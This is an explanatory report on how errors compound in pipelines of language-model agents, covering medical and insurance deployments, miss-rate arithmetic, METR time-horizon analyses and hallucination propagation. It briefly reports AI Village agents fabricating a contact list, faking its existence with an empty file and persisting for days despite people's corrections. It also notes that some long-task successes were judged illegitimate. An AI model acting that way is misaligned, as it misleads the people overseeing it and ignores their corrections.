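# How errors compound in pipelines of AI models and agents

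## Pipelines of language models and the two kinds of error

In a pipeline of AI models, the output of each stage becomes the input of the next. A stage can be a model, an agent, a software tool or a person. Many pipelines rely on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore summarise documents, answer questions and follow instructions. Every stage makes some mistakes. Some mistakes accumulate along the pipeline, while later stages catch others, so the whole pipeline can be much less reliable or much more reliable than any single stage.

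A stage may be a single request to an LLM or an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent as an LLM together with software that lets it work in a loop of planning a step, acting with its tools and observing the result. A workflow instead runs LLM tasks in an order fixed in advance. Agents and workflows differ in flexibility, but both can pass errors along, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

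### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital uses a pipeline to screen new prescriptions. A patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor wants to add an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause bleeding. The first stage reads the patient's record and lists current medicines. The second retrieves guidance on those medicines, the third judges whether the two drugs interact dangerously, and the fourth writes a short summary. The summary then goes to a checker, which is a model, program or person that accepts or rejects another stage's output. In this hospital the checker is another LLM, and a pharmacist makes the final decision.

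Suppose the record mentions warfarin only in a scanned letter, and the first stage leaves it off the list. The second stage then retrieves correct guidance on the antibiotic alone, the third correctly finds no interaction among the drugs it received, and the fourth accurately summarises that finding. The summary lacks the interaction warning even though only the first stage made an error.

In a 2025 Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. It starts with a single "seed" error, which is hard to predict because the abilities of LLMs are uneven in ways that human abilities usually are not. An agent may summarise market trends flawlessly but read graphs unreliably. Small changes in wording can alter its output, random sampling can make it respond differently to the same input, and it can lose track of instructions in long tasks. The next agent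 typically accepts the faulty output as valid and builds on it, where a human colleague might have questioned it. Reid and colleagues therefore warn that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system.

According to the 2026 report, cascades are more likely when agents exchange free text, where a wrong statement can look acceptable in many ways, when they share an underlying model and so have the same weaknesses, and when they lose track of the overall objective and so pass errors on unchecked. One remedy is to use a form with fixed fields for every handover. In the report's example of a travel-booking assistant, an empty field for the departure airport stops the booking until someone supplies the missing detail. A form would help less in the hospital example, because a list of medicines with one drug missing looks just like a complete list.

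Reid and colleagues also describe a real case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 model made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The group already included models from different companies, so variety alone did not stop the error from spreading.

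### Pipelines in use in 2026

Most commercial systems are simpler than AI Village. After consulting insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and agent suppliers, Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, organisations rarely connected agents deliberately. In customer-facing systems, one agent might route a query to a specialist agent and pass on the whole original context, often with only one agent active at a time. This makes misunderstandings less likely. Some organisations have nevertheless used longer pipelines for decisions about money and medicine.

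The insurer Allianz launched a pipeline of AI agents in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils during power cuts. According to Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing*, a planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent oversees data security. Other agents check the customer's coverage, confirm the weather event, look for fraud and determine the payout. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarises the agents' decisions for a person, who decides on payment. The claims are small, and processing time for those under 500 Australian dollars fell from about seven days to less than one, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

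In a higher-stakes pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions with what its proposal calls a "multi-agent AI system". The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The system first verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the prescription label or pill bottle, and checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for more recent prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, screens for harmful interactions, and applies clinical guidelines. It sends approved renewals to a pharmacy and cases that look complex or unsafe to a physician. Another LLM reviews the conversations, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician. The system is not allowed to renew controlled substances, but it can renew roughly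 190 medicines, including blood thinners such as apixaban.

Under the draft agreement, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 after they reach it, and a monthly sample of 5–10% from then on. When Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the program was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every refill. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data, published by the broadcaster KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January through September.

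Hospitals also use LLMs for reading and retrieval, the first steps in the drug example. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the patient-record system of a European university hospital. The assistant draws on patient data, clinical documents and medical literature, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it over five months. Clinicians sent less feedback during routine use than during the pilot. Yuksel concluded that hospitals also need automated monitoring because voluntary reports dwindle.

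### Misses and false alarms

A screening system can make two kinds of error. A miss is a hazard or mistake that the system fails to catch. A false alarm is a harmless case or correct answer that the system flags or rejects. The miss rate is the share of hazardous cases that get through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system stops. The two rates have different denominators, and a single accuracy figure mixes them.

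When hazards are rare, a system can miss many of them and still agree with doctors in nearly every case. Doctronic reports 97% agreement between its system and human doctors. In an invented example with the same agreement rate, a system reviews 1,000 renewal requests, 20 of them dangerous. It refuses 10 of the dangerous requests and grants the other 10, so it misses half of the hazards. It also refuses 20 harmless requests. A physician who judges every case correctly would still agree with the system on 970 of the 1,000 requests (97%), and on 960 of the 970 that it grants (about 99%).

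In general, if h is the share of cases that contain a hazard, p the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

overall error rate = h × p + (1 − h) × f.

In the overall error rate, the miss rate is multiplied by h, the share of cases that are hazardous. If one case in a thousand is hazardous, a system that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, even though its miss rate is 100%.

The Utah agreement requires separate agreement rates for accepted and denied requests, which is more informative than one combined rate. But the rate for accepted requests can only show what share of the requests the system accepted were misses, not what share of the dangerous requests it missed. Other evidence from the pilot is mildly reassuring. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state presented to the medical board, describes the system as generally overcautious, which suggests that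 many disagreements were false alarms. It also reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, lists no reported disagreement above "minor-to-moderate risk" and no serious safety incident. These ratings cover only cases where the system and a clinician disagreed, and a hazard that both overlooked would count as agreement.

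### Series and redundant arrangements

In a series arrangement, the whole fails if any one part fails. The first four stages of the hospital pipeline form a series because the warning is lost if the record reader omits warfarin, the search returns the wrong guidance, the third stage misjudges the interaction, or the summary leaves it out. In a redundant arrangement, the whole fails only if several or all of the parts fail on the same case. The checker and the pharmacist are meant to provide redundancy, since either might catch what the earlier stages missed.

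They can do so only if they have the necessary information. A pharmacist who opens the patient's record may find the scanned letter, but one who reads only the summary, however carefully, cannot learn about the warfarin or catch the first stage's omission. The same caution applies to the Allianz system to the extent that the person who decides on payment relies on the audit agent's summary.

The same system can also be redundant for misses but in series for false alarms. Suppose that the checker and the pharmacist must both approve a prescription. A hazard then passes only if both miss it, but one mistaken objection blocks a harmless prescription and may delay a medicine the patient needs. If one approval were enough, a hazard would pass if either reviewer missed it, and a harmless prescription would be blocked only if both objected. When everyone must approve, adding a reviewer can only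 lower the miss rate and can only raise the false-alarm rate, provided that the addition does not change how the others work.

### When two reviewers miss the same cases

How far the second reviewer lowers the miss rate depends on the conditional probability that reviewer B misses a hazard given that reviewer A has missed it. Their errors are independent if A missing a hazard makes B neither more nor less likely to miss it. The conditional probability then equals B's ordinary miss rate, and the chance that both miss a hazard is the product of their two miss rates.

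Take 100 cases that all contain a hazard, and two reviewers who each miss 10 of them. The misses can overlap to different degrees:

| Pattern of misses | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Neither misses | B's miss rate where A missed | Error correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 0 |
| Same cases are hard for both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 50% | 0.44 |
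| Identical | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 1 |

The error correlation ρ measures how strongly two reviewers tend to err on the same cases, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If each reviewer misses a share p of hazards, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1, adding a second reviewer cuts the miss rate from 10% to 1% if errors are independent and to 5% if ρ is about 0.44, but leaves it at 10% if errors always coincide.

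Shared difficulty alone can produce the overlap in the middle row, even if the reviewers never communicate or copy each other. Suppose that 80 of the 100 hazards are easy and both reviewers catch all of them. The other 20 are hard, perhaps because the decisive fact is in a scanned letter, and each reviewer independently misses half of these. Each then misses 10 hazards, and both miss the same 5, a quarter of the hard ones. If the reviewers are also built alike, the overlap can grow. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when agents that confirm one another are in effect the same agent under different labels, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

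Overlapping mistakes make a second reviewer less useful as a safeguard, but they reduce the number of failures in a series arrangement, where a miss by either A or B is enough to cause harm. Of the 100 cases, 19 would fail with independent errors, 15 with the overlap in the middle row, and 10 with identical errors.

In every row, testing the two reviewers separately would show that each misses 10% of hazards. From those rates alone, one can infer only that between 0% and 10% of hazards get past both reviewers and that between 10% and 20% get past at least one. To narrow those ranges, someone has to test both reviewers on the same hazardous cases and count how many both miss.

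## How misses accumulate along a chain

A chain is a series arrangement, like the first four stages of the hospital pipeline. The easiest way to find its failure rate is to calculate the probability that all its stages succeed and subtract that from one.

### The product rule

Let pᵢ be the miss rate of stage i, so that the stage handles a hazardous case correctly with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the stages' errors are independent, the chance that all N stages are correct is the product of these probabilities. The chain's miss rate P is what remains:

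P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If every stage has the same miss rate p, this becomes P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When N × p is small, P is close to Np, because few cases go wrong at two stages. For longer chains the approximation is too high, since it counts a case twice if two stages miss it. With a miss rate of 2% at every stage, the figures are:

| Number of stages | Approximation Np | Exact miss rate of the chain |
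|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 64% |

If each stage is right 98% of the time, a chain of 35 stages loses more than half of the hazards that enter it.

A designer can also start from a target for the whole chain and work backwards. The miss rate that each stage may have is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N).

To keep the total miss rate to 1% over 20 stages, each stage may miss only about 0.05% of hazards, or one in 2,000. The designer can try to reach that rate by improving the stages, for example by having several models vote at each one, or can relax the requirement by using fewer stages. With five stages, each may miss about 0.2%.

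Stages rarely have equal miss rates, and the worst stage contributes the most to the total. If the record reader misses 5% of hazards and the three stages after it miss 1% each, the chain misses 7.8%. Making one later stage perfect would lower this only to 6.9%, while cutting the record reader's miss rate to 1% would lower it to 3.9%.

### Stages that fail on the same cases

The product rule depends on independence, but two limits hold however the errors are related:

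max pᵢ ≤ P ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ).

The chain misses at least as many cases as its worst stage, because every miss by that stage is a miss by the chain. It misses at most the sum of all the stages' misses. If five stages each miss 2% of hazardous cases, the chain therefore misses between 2%, when all five miss the same cases, and 10%, when no two miss the same case. If the stages' misses are independent, the chain misses 9.6%, which is close to the maximum.

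Real stages may well fall between these extremes because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hazardous cases are hard. Every stage misses 20% of the hard cases, independently of the other stages, and none of the easy ones, so its overall miss rate is still 2%. Here are the numbers of cases, out of 1,000, that chains of different lengths would miss:

| How the misses overlap | 5 stages | 20 stages | 50 stages |
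|---|---|---|---|
| No two stages miss the same case | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Independent | 96 | 332 | 636 |
| Only a hard tenth of cases is at risk | 67 | 99 | 100 |
| All stages miss the same cases | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If each stage's overall miss rate stays fixed, positive correlation between misses makes a chain more reliable. A second miss on a case the chain has already lost does no further damage, so fewer cases are lost when misses overlap. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard cases in which the stages err independently on each case and share the same miss rate q for that case. The chance that a case gets through all N stages, (1 − q)ᴺ, is a convex function of q, so its average over the cases is at least as high as its value at the average miss rate.

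Overlap is a weak reason to build every stage from the same model. The gain depends on that model being as accurate at each job as the specialised models it replaces, and the remaining misses fall on a particular group. In the 50-stage example, the chain loses nearly every hard case, so if those cases are patients whose records contain scanned letters, the pipeline gives them almost no protection.

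### Early errors that raise later error rates

When stages miss the same items because those items are hard for all of them, the overlap doesn't change each stage's miss rate. But an error at one stage can also cause errors at the next, as when a made-up figure in one agent's summary misleads another agent. Language models make more mistakes when their input already contains some, so these errors raise the miss rates of later stages.

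The effect on the chain depends on whether the early error had already spoiled the result. The product rule is exact under any dependence between stages if each stage's miss rate is measured only on cases that all earlier stages handled correctly. Suppose stage A misses 2% of hazards, and stage B misses 2% after a correct output from A but 50% after a wrong one. B's overall miss rate in the pipeline is about 3%, but the chain still misses only 4% of hazards, because B's extra errors fall on cases that A had already missed. Using B's overall rate in the simple product rule would overestimate the chain's miss rate at 4.9%.

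Small flaws that would be harmless alone are a greater danger, because they can make the next step fail more often. Suppose 10% of A's notes to B are technically correct but confusing, and B's miss rate after such a note is 20% instead of 2%. B's overall miss rate rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A test of B on clean inputs would show 2%, understating that rate by almost half, and a test of A might show no errors because its notes are technically correct.

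### Repair

Later stages sometimes correct earlier errors, which the product rule does not account for. For example, the stage that checks for drug interactions might detect that a patient with an irregular heartbeat has no blood thinner listed, and send the record back for another reading.

A two-state model captures this. After each stage the work on a case is either right or wrong. A stage turns right work wrong at rate g and wrong work right at rate r. If w is the share of cases that are wrong before a stage, the share afterwards is

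w′ = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)g.

The share stops changing when new errors and repairs balance, which happens when wr = (1 − w)g. Solving for w gives a long-run wrong share of g/(g + r). A chain that starts with no errors approaches this level step by step, and after n stages the wrong share is

wₙ = g/(g + r) × [1 − (1 − g − r)ⁿ].

With new errors at 2% and repairs at 20% per stage, the wrong share levels off at 0.02/0.22, or about 9%:

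| Stages | Wrong share without repair | Wrong share with 20% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 33% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 64% | 9.1% |

Repair makes little difference in a short chain, which has few errors to correct and few later stages to correct them. The difference becomes large in a long chain, even though each stage here fixes only one wrong case in five.

Even if every stage corrected every error it received, 2% of cases would still be wrong at the end, because no later stage can correct the last stage's own errors. To bring the long-run share of wrong cases down to 1% with a repair rate of 20%, the designer has to reduce new errors to about 0.2% per stage. This limit is looser than the 0.05% that a 20-stage chain needs without repair, and it holds for chains of any length.

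The model is too optimistic when some errors cannot be repaired. If a quarter of new errors leave no trace that a later stage could detect, each stage introduces such errors at a rate of 0.5%, and after 50 stages they alone have spoiled 22% of cases. For the invented contact list in AI Village, the repair rate was close to zero.

Repair also comes too late if the pipeline has already acted on the error. In the 50-stage example, 64% of cases are wrong at some point, with or without repair. If an agent sends a payment or a prescription while the case is wrong, correcting the record later does not undo the action.

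### Ord's half-life model

A single agent working through a long task is also a chain of steps, and researchers have far more data on such agents than on multi-stage pipelines. Much of it comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks the agent is expected to complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a falling S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, and agents typically finish such tasks several times faster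 than people.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something fails, calls the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. (The term has nothing to do with hazardous cases.) A constant hazard rate is the product rule with very many tiny stages. It gives each agent a half-life, as with a radioactive atom, and the half-life equals the 50% horizon T₅₀. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

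S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work only a quarter of the time.

The model also determines the other horizons from T₅₀. An agent succeeds with probability q on tasks of length T₅₀ × ln(q)/ln(0.5). For 80% this is 0.322 × T₅₀, or about a third of T₅₀, because 0.8³ is roughly one half. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter rather than the predicted third, a difference Ord judged to be within the margin of error.

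A constant hazard rate fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord offered two explanations. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, in which case their success rate would flatten out as it does in the repair model. Alternatively, the flattening may come from averaging people of different ability, each with a constant hazard rate. Ord added in a footnote that averaging tasks of different difficulty could have the same effect on the curves for AI agents.

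### Hazard rates that appear to decline

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)ᵏ].

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k = 1, the hazard rate is constant; if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on; and if k is above 1, it rises. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but k had barely changed over time. If k is 0.6, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Their 80% horizon is then about a seventh of their 50% horizon, compared with about a third under the half-life model.

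The failure rate can fall along a chain even when agents don't become safer the further they get. In the table of 1,000 cases above, take the row where only a hard tenth of cases is at risk. Each hard case faces the same 20% risk at every stage. Yet 2% of the cases that reach the first stage fail there, compared with 0.3% of those that reach the tenth and 0.03% of those that reach the twentieth. The average falls because the hard cases drop out first and leave the easy ones behind.

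Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can be explained in the same way. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp[−Z(t/s)ᵏ]. METR's curve is an average over tasks with different values of Z. Zhao showed that a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 can arise from any true shape of 0.6 or more, given a suitable spread of difficulties. The hazard rate within each task may therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data on the curve alone would not determine which. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate and let difficulty vary widely between tasks. The Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which on Ord's reading would mean a strongly declining hazard rate.

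Tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its half-life were the same on all these tasks and METR ran each one its usual six times, GPT-5 should succeed every time or fail every time on no more than about 7% of them.

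The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AIs. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AIs hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs. By contrast, the half-life model predicts that an agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 98% of two-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones.

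### What repeated runs can add

Zhao proposed using repeated runs of the same task to separate differences in hazard rate between tasks from changes in the rate within a task. If each task has a constant hazard rate, completing it twice in two attempts is as likely as completing one task that is twice as long and equally difficult per minute. The curve for "both runs succeed" should then look like the ordinary curve with every task length halved. The gap between the two curves is wider than a factor of two if the hazard rate falls within a task, and narrower if it rises. In Zhao's model the factor is 2^(1/k).

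Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a declining hazard rate in any of the main analyses, but the intervals for some of the stronger models lay entirely on the side of a rising one. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to guard against runs failing together because of a shared technical fault, the interval lay entirely on the rising side for all five strong models in METR's older data and three of five in the newer data. The finding is fragile, because it held for none of ten models when the newer data was restricted to tasks that METR had timed with people.

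All these estimates depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. If longer tasks are harder from the start, for example because their instructions are longer, success falls faster with length even if the hazard rate never rises within any task. Researchers usually cannot detect this from records of whether the agent finished each task, since a single falling curve can fit all the results. They have to record whether the agent was still correct at a fixed point along the way.

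### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with a simple arithmetic chain. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplied the previous result by the next number from one list and added the next number from the other. It had to report every result, so Zhao could check every step. The 24-step version of each problem was the first 24 steps of its 48-step version.

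Each of four preregistered experiments used 100 fresh problems and ran each one eight times at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on chains of 48 and 96 steps. In all four, the models did worse on the shared first steps when those steps belonged to the longer task:

| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Drop in the share of runs with all these steps correct |
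|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. The longer version did worse on 65 of the 100 problems and better on 17. Some of gpt-oss-20b's failures at 96 steps came from runs with no usable answer, but even if all of these runs had got the first 48 steps right, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

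Earlier mistakes cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao also measured how often runs that were correct up to a given point went wrong there. In the replication, with the sampling settings that Qwen3-8B's developers recommend, 1.8% of runs that were correct through step 18 went wrong on steps 19–24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

The third experiment suggested that the longer lists were the main cause of the drop for Qwen3-8B. Zhao gave the model the longer lists but asked for only the first 24 results, and most of the drop remained. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read) to the prompt. They also led the model to write more, so the experiment does not show whether it had trouble finding the right entry or lost track during a longer calculation. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about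 half of the drop, and asking for more results also seemed to contribute.

The models also failed more often in the second half of a run. If a run's failure rate were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would equal the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen3-8B's actual chance was on average 50 to 63 percentage points lower than that, and gpt-oss-20b's, over 96 steps, was 13 points lower. This comparison uses different points within the same runs, so unlike the estimates from METR's data, it does not depend on the prefix assumption.

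When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25–48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the failure rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting a long job into shorter ones may therefore help, but only if someone or something checks the intermediate result before passing it on. Otherwise the new task may start from a wrong number.

The experiments tested only two small models on one kind of arithmetic, without tools or decisions, so the evidence is narrow. They do show that a miss rate measured on short jobs can be too low for the same steps in a longer job. Anyone who uses such a rate in the product rule, or as g in the repair model, would then underestimate how often the whole chain fails.

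### Time horizons in 2026

Horizons have lengthened quickly since Ord's first analysis. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR has few very long tasks and the best models complete most of its suite. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *METR Benchmarking*, Metavert's summary of METR's figures as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days for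 horizons since 2023. It also notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Everyday work may also be harder than METR's self-contained tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's published figures for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's.

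For high-stakes work the 50% horizon is of limited use, and converting it to a stricter standard depends heavily on the assumed curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, like the estimate for Opus 4.6, the half-life model and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 give:

| Required success rate | Task length, half-life model | Task length, Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
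| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, but according to Ord, it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord therefore calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

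## What happens to an error as agents pass it on

An error changes form as agents work on it, which affects how easily a later stage can find and correct it. The product rule and the repair model don't capture this, because they treat a case as either right or wrong. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates these changes with a pipeline that writes financial reports. A Researcher agent extracts figures from a company's filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into prose, and a Reviewer checks the finished text.

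Suppose the Researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses that figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3% in a year. The Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The Reviewer, which has no filings to compare the text with, finds it consistent and approves it. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion means the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so costs actually fell by about 4%.

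Any of the agents might have corrected the figure instead. At the first handover, this would have meant replacing one number. By the end, it would also have meant recalculating the growth rate and deleting the explanation.

### Errors in a model's own history

A single agent also passes work to itself, because on each turn it reads its earlier answers before writing the next one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether mistakes in those earlier answers lead to more mistakes.

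In one experiment, each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns.

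Accuracy on individual turns fell too. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited wrong total cannot explain the decline. The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

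Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the history contained more errors. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

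Reasoning before answering made a much larger difference. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training may have made these models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. They also worked out each turn afresh, without referring to earlier answers in their written reasoning. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Agents that reason before they answer may therefore be less prone to it, but this evidence comes from one family of models on one arithmetic task.

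Asking a model to check itself was less reliable. The researchers told models to recalculate the whole sum before each new turn. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. That suits a running total, where only the latest total matters, but it would be risky for a medical record in which an old letter may contain the decisive fact.

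Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work, where it is often unclear which step was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the task failed. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). These estimates are judgements based on how the failures looked, since nobody altered the histories to see whether the agents would then have succeeded.

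Because self-conditioning begins only after the first error, it matters most when one conversation contains many separate jobs, such as summarising 100 patients' records in turn. Suppose the error rate on the next record is a + bx, where x is the share of earlier records the model got wrong. The share of wrong records then settles where x = a + bx, which gives

x = a/(1 − b).

With a = 2% and b = 0.5, the long-run error rate is 4%. With b = 0.8, it is 10%, five times the rate with a clean history. Starting a new conversation for each record would keep the error rate at 2%.

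### From raw fact to finished prose

When a different agent takes over, it may not see where its input came from. Singh and Pawar describe four states of a hallucination (a fluent but false or unsupported statement). It begins as a raw fact, such as the $71.2 billion. It becomes derived when an agent calculates something from it, narrative when another agent works it into an explanation, and invisible when a reviewer has approved the text and nothing in it points back to the original mistake.

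To test this, they ran the four-agent pipeline on 140 questions about real company filings from the FinanceBench collection. GPT-4o mini played all four agents. After the Researcher had finished, a program altered 346 figures, two or three for each question. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. Two detectors then examined every agent's text. GPT-4o, given no reference figures, judged whether a claim looked suspicious, and a program compared numbers with the correct ones.

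| Text examined | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors number matching found | Errors at least one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final text. Detection fell most when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and changed little at the Reviewer's stage.

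Part of the decline in the table may reflect errors that had disappeared from the text, rather than errors that remained but went undetected. In a later experiment with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no checks, 92.2% of the planted values still appeared in the Analyst's text but only 65.9% in the Writer's. However, even when the Writer leaves out a wrong number, a growth rate calculated from it can remain.

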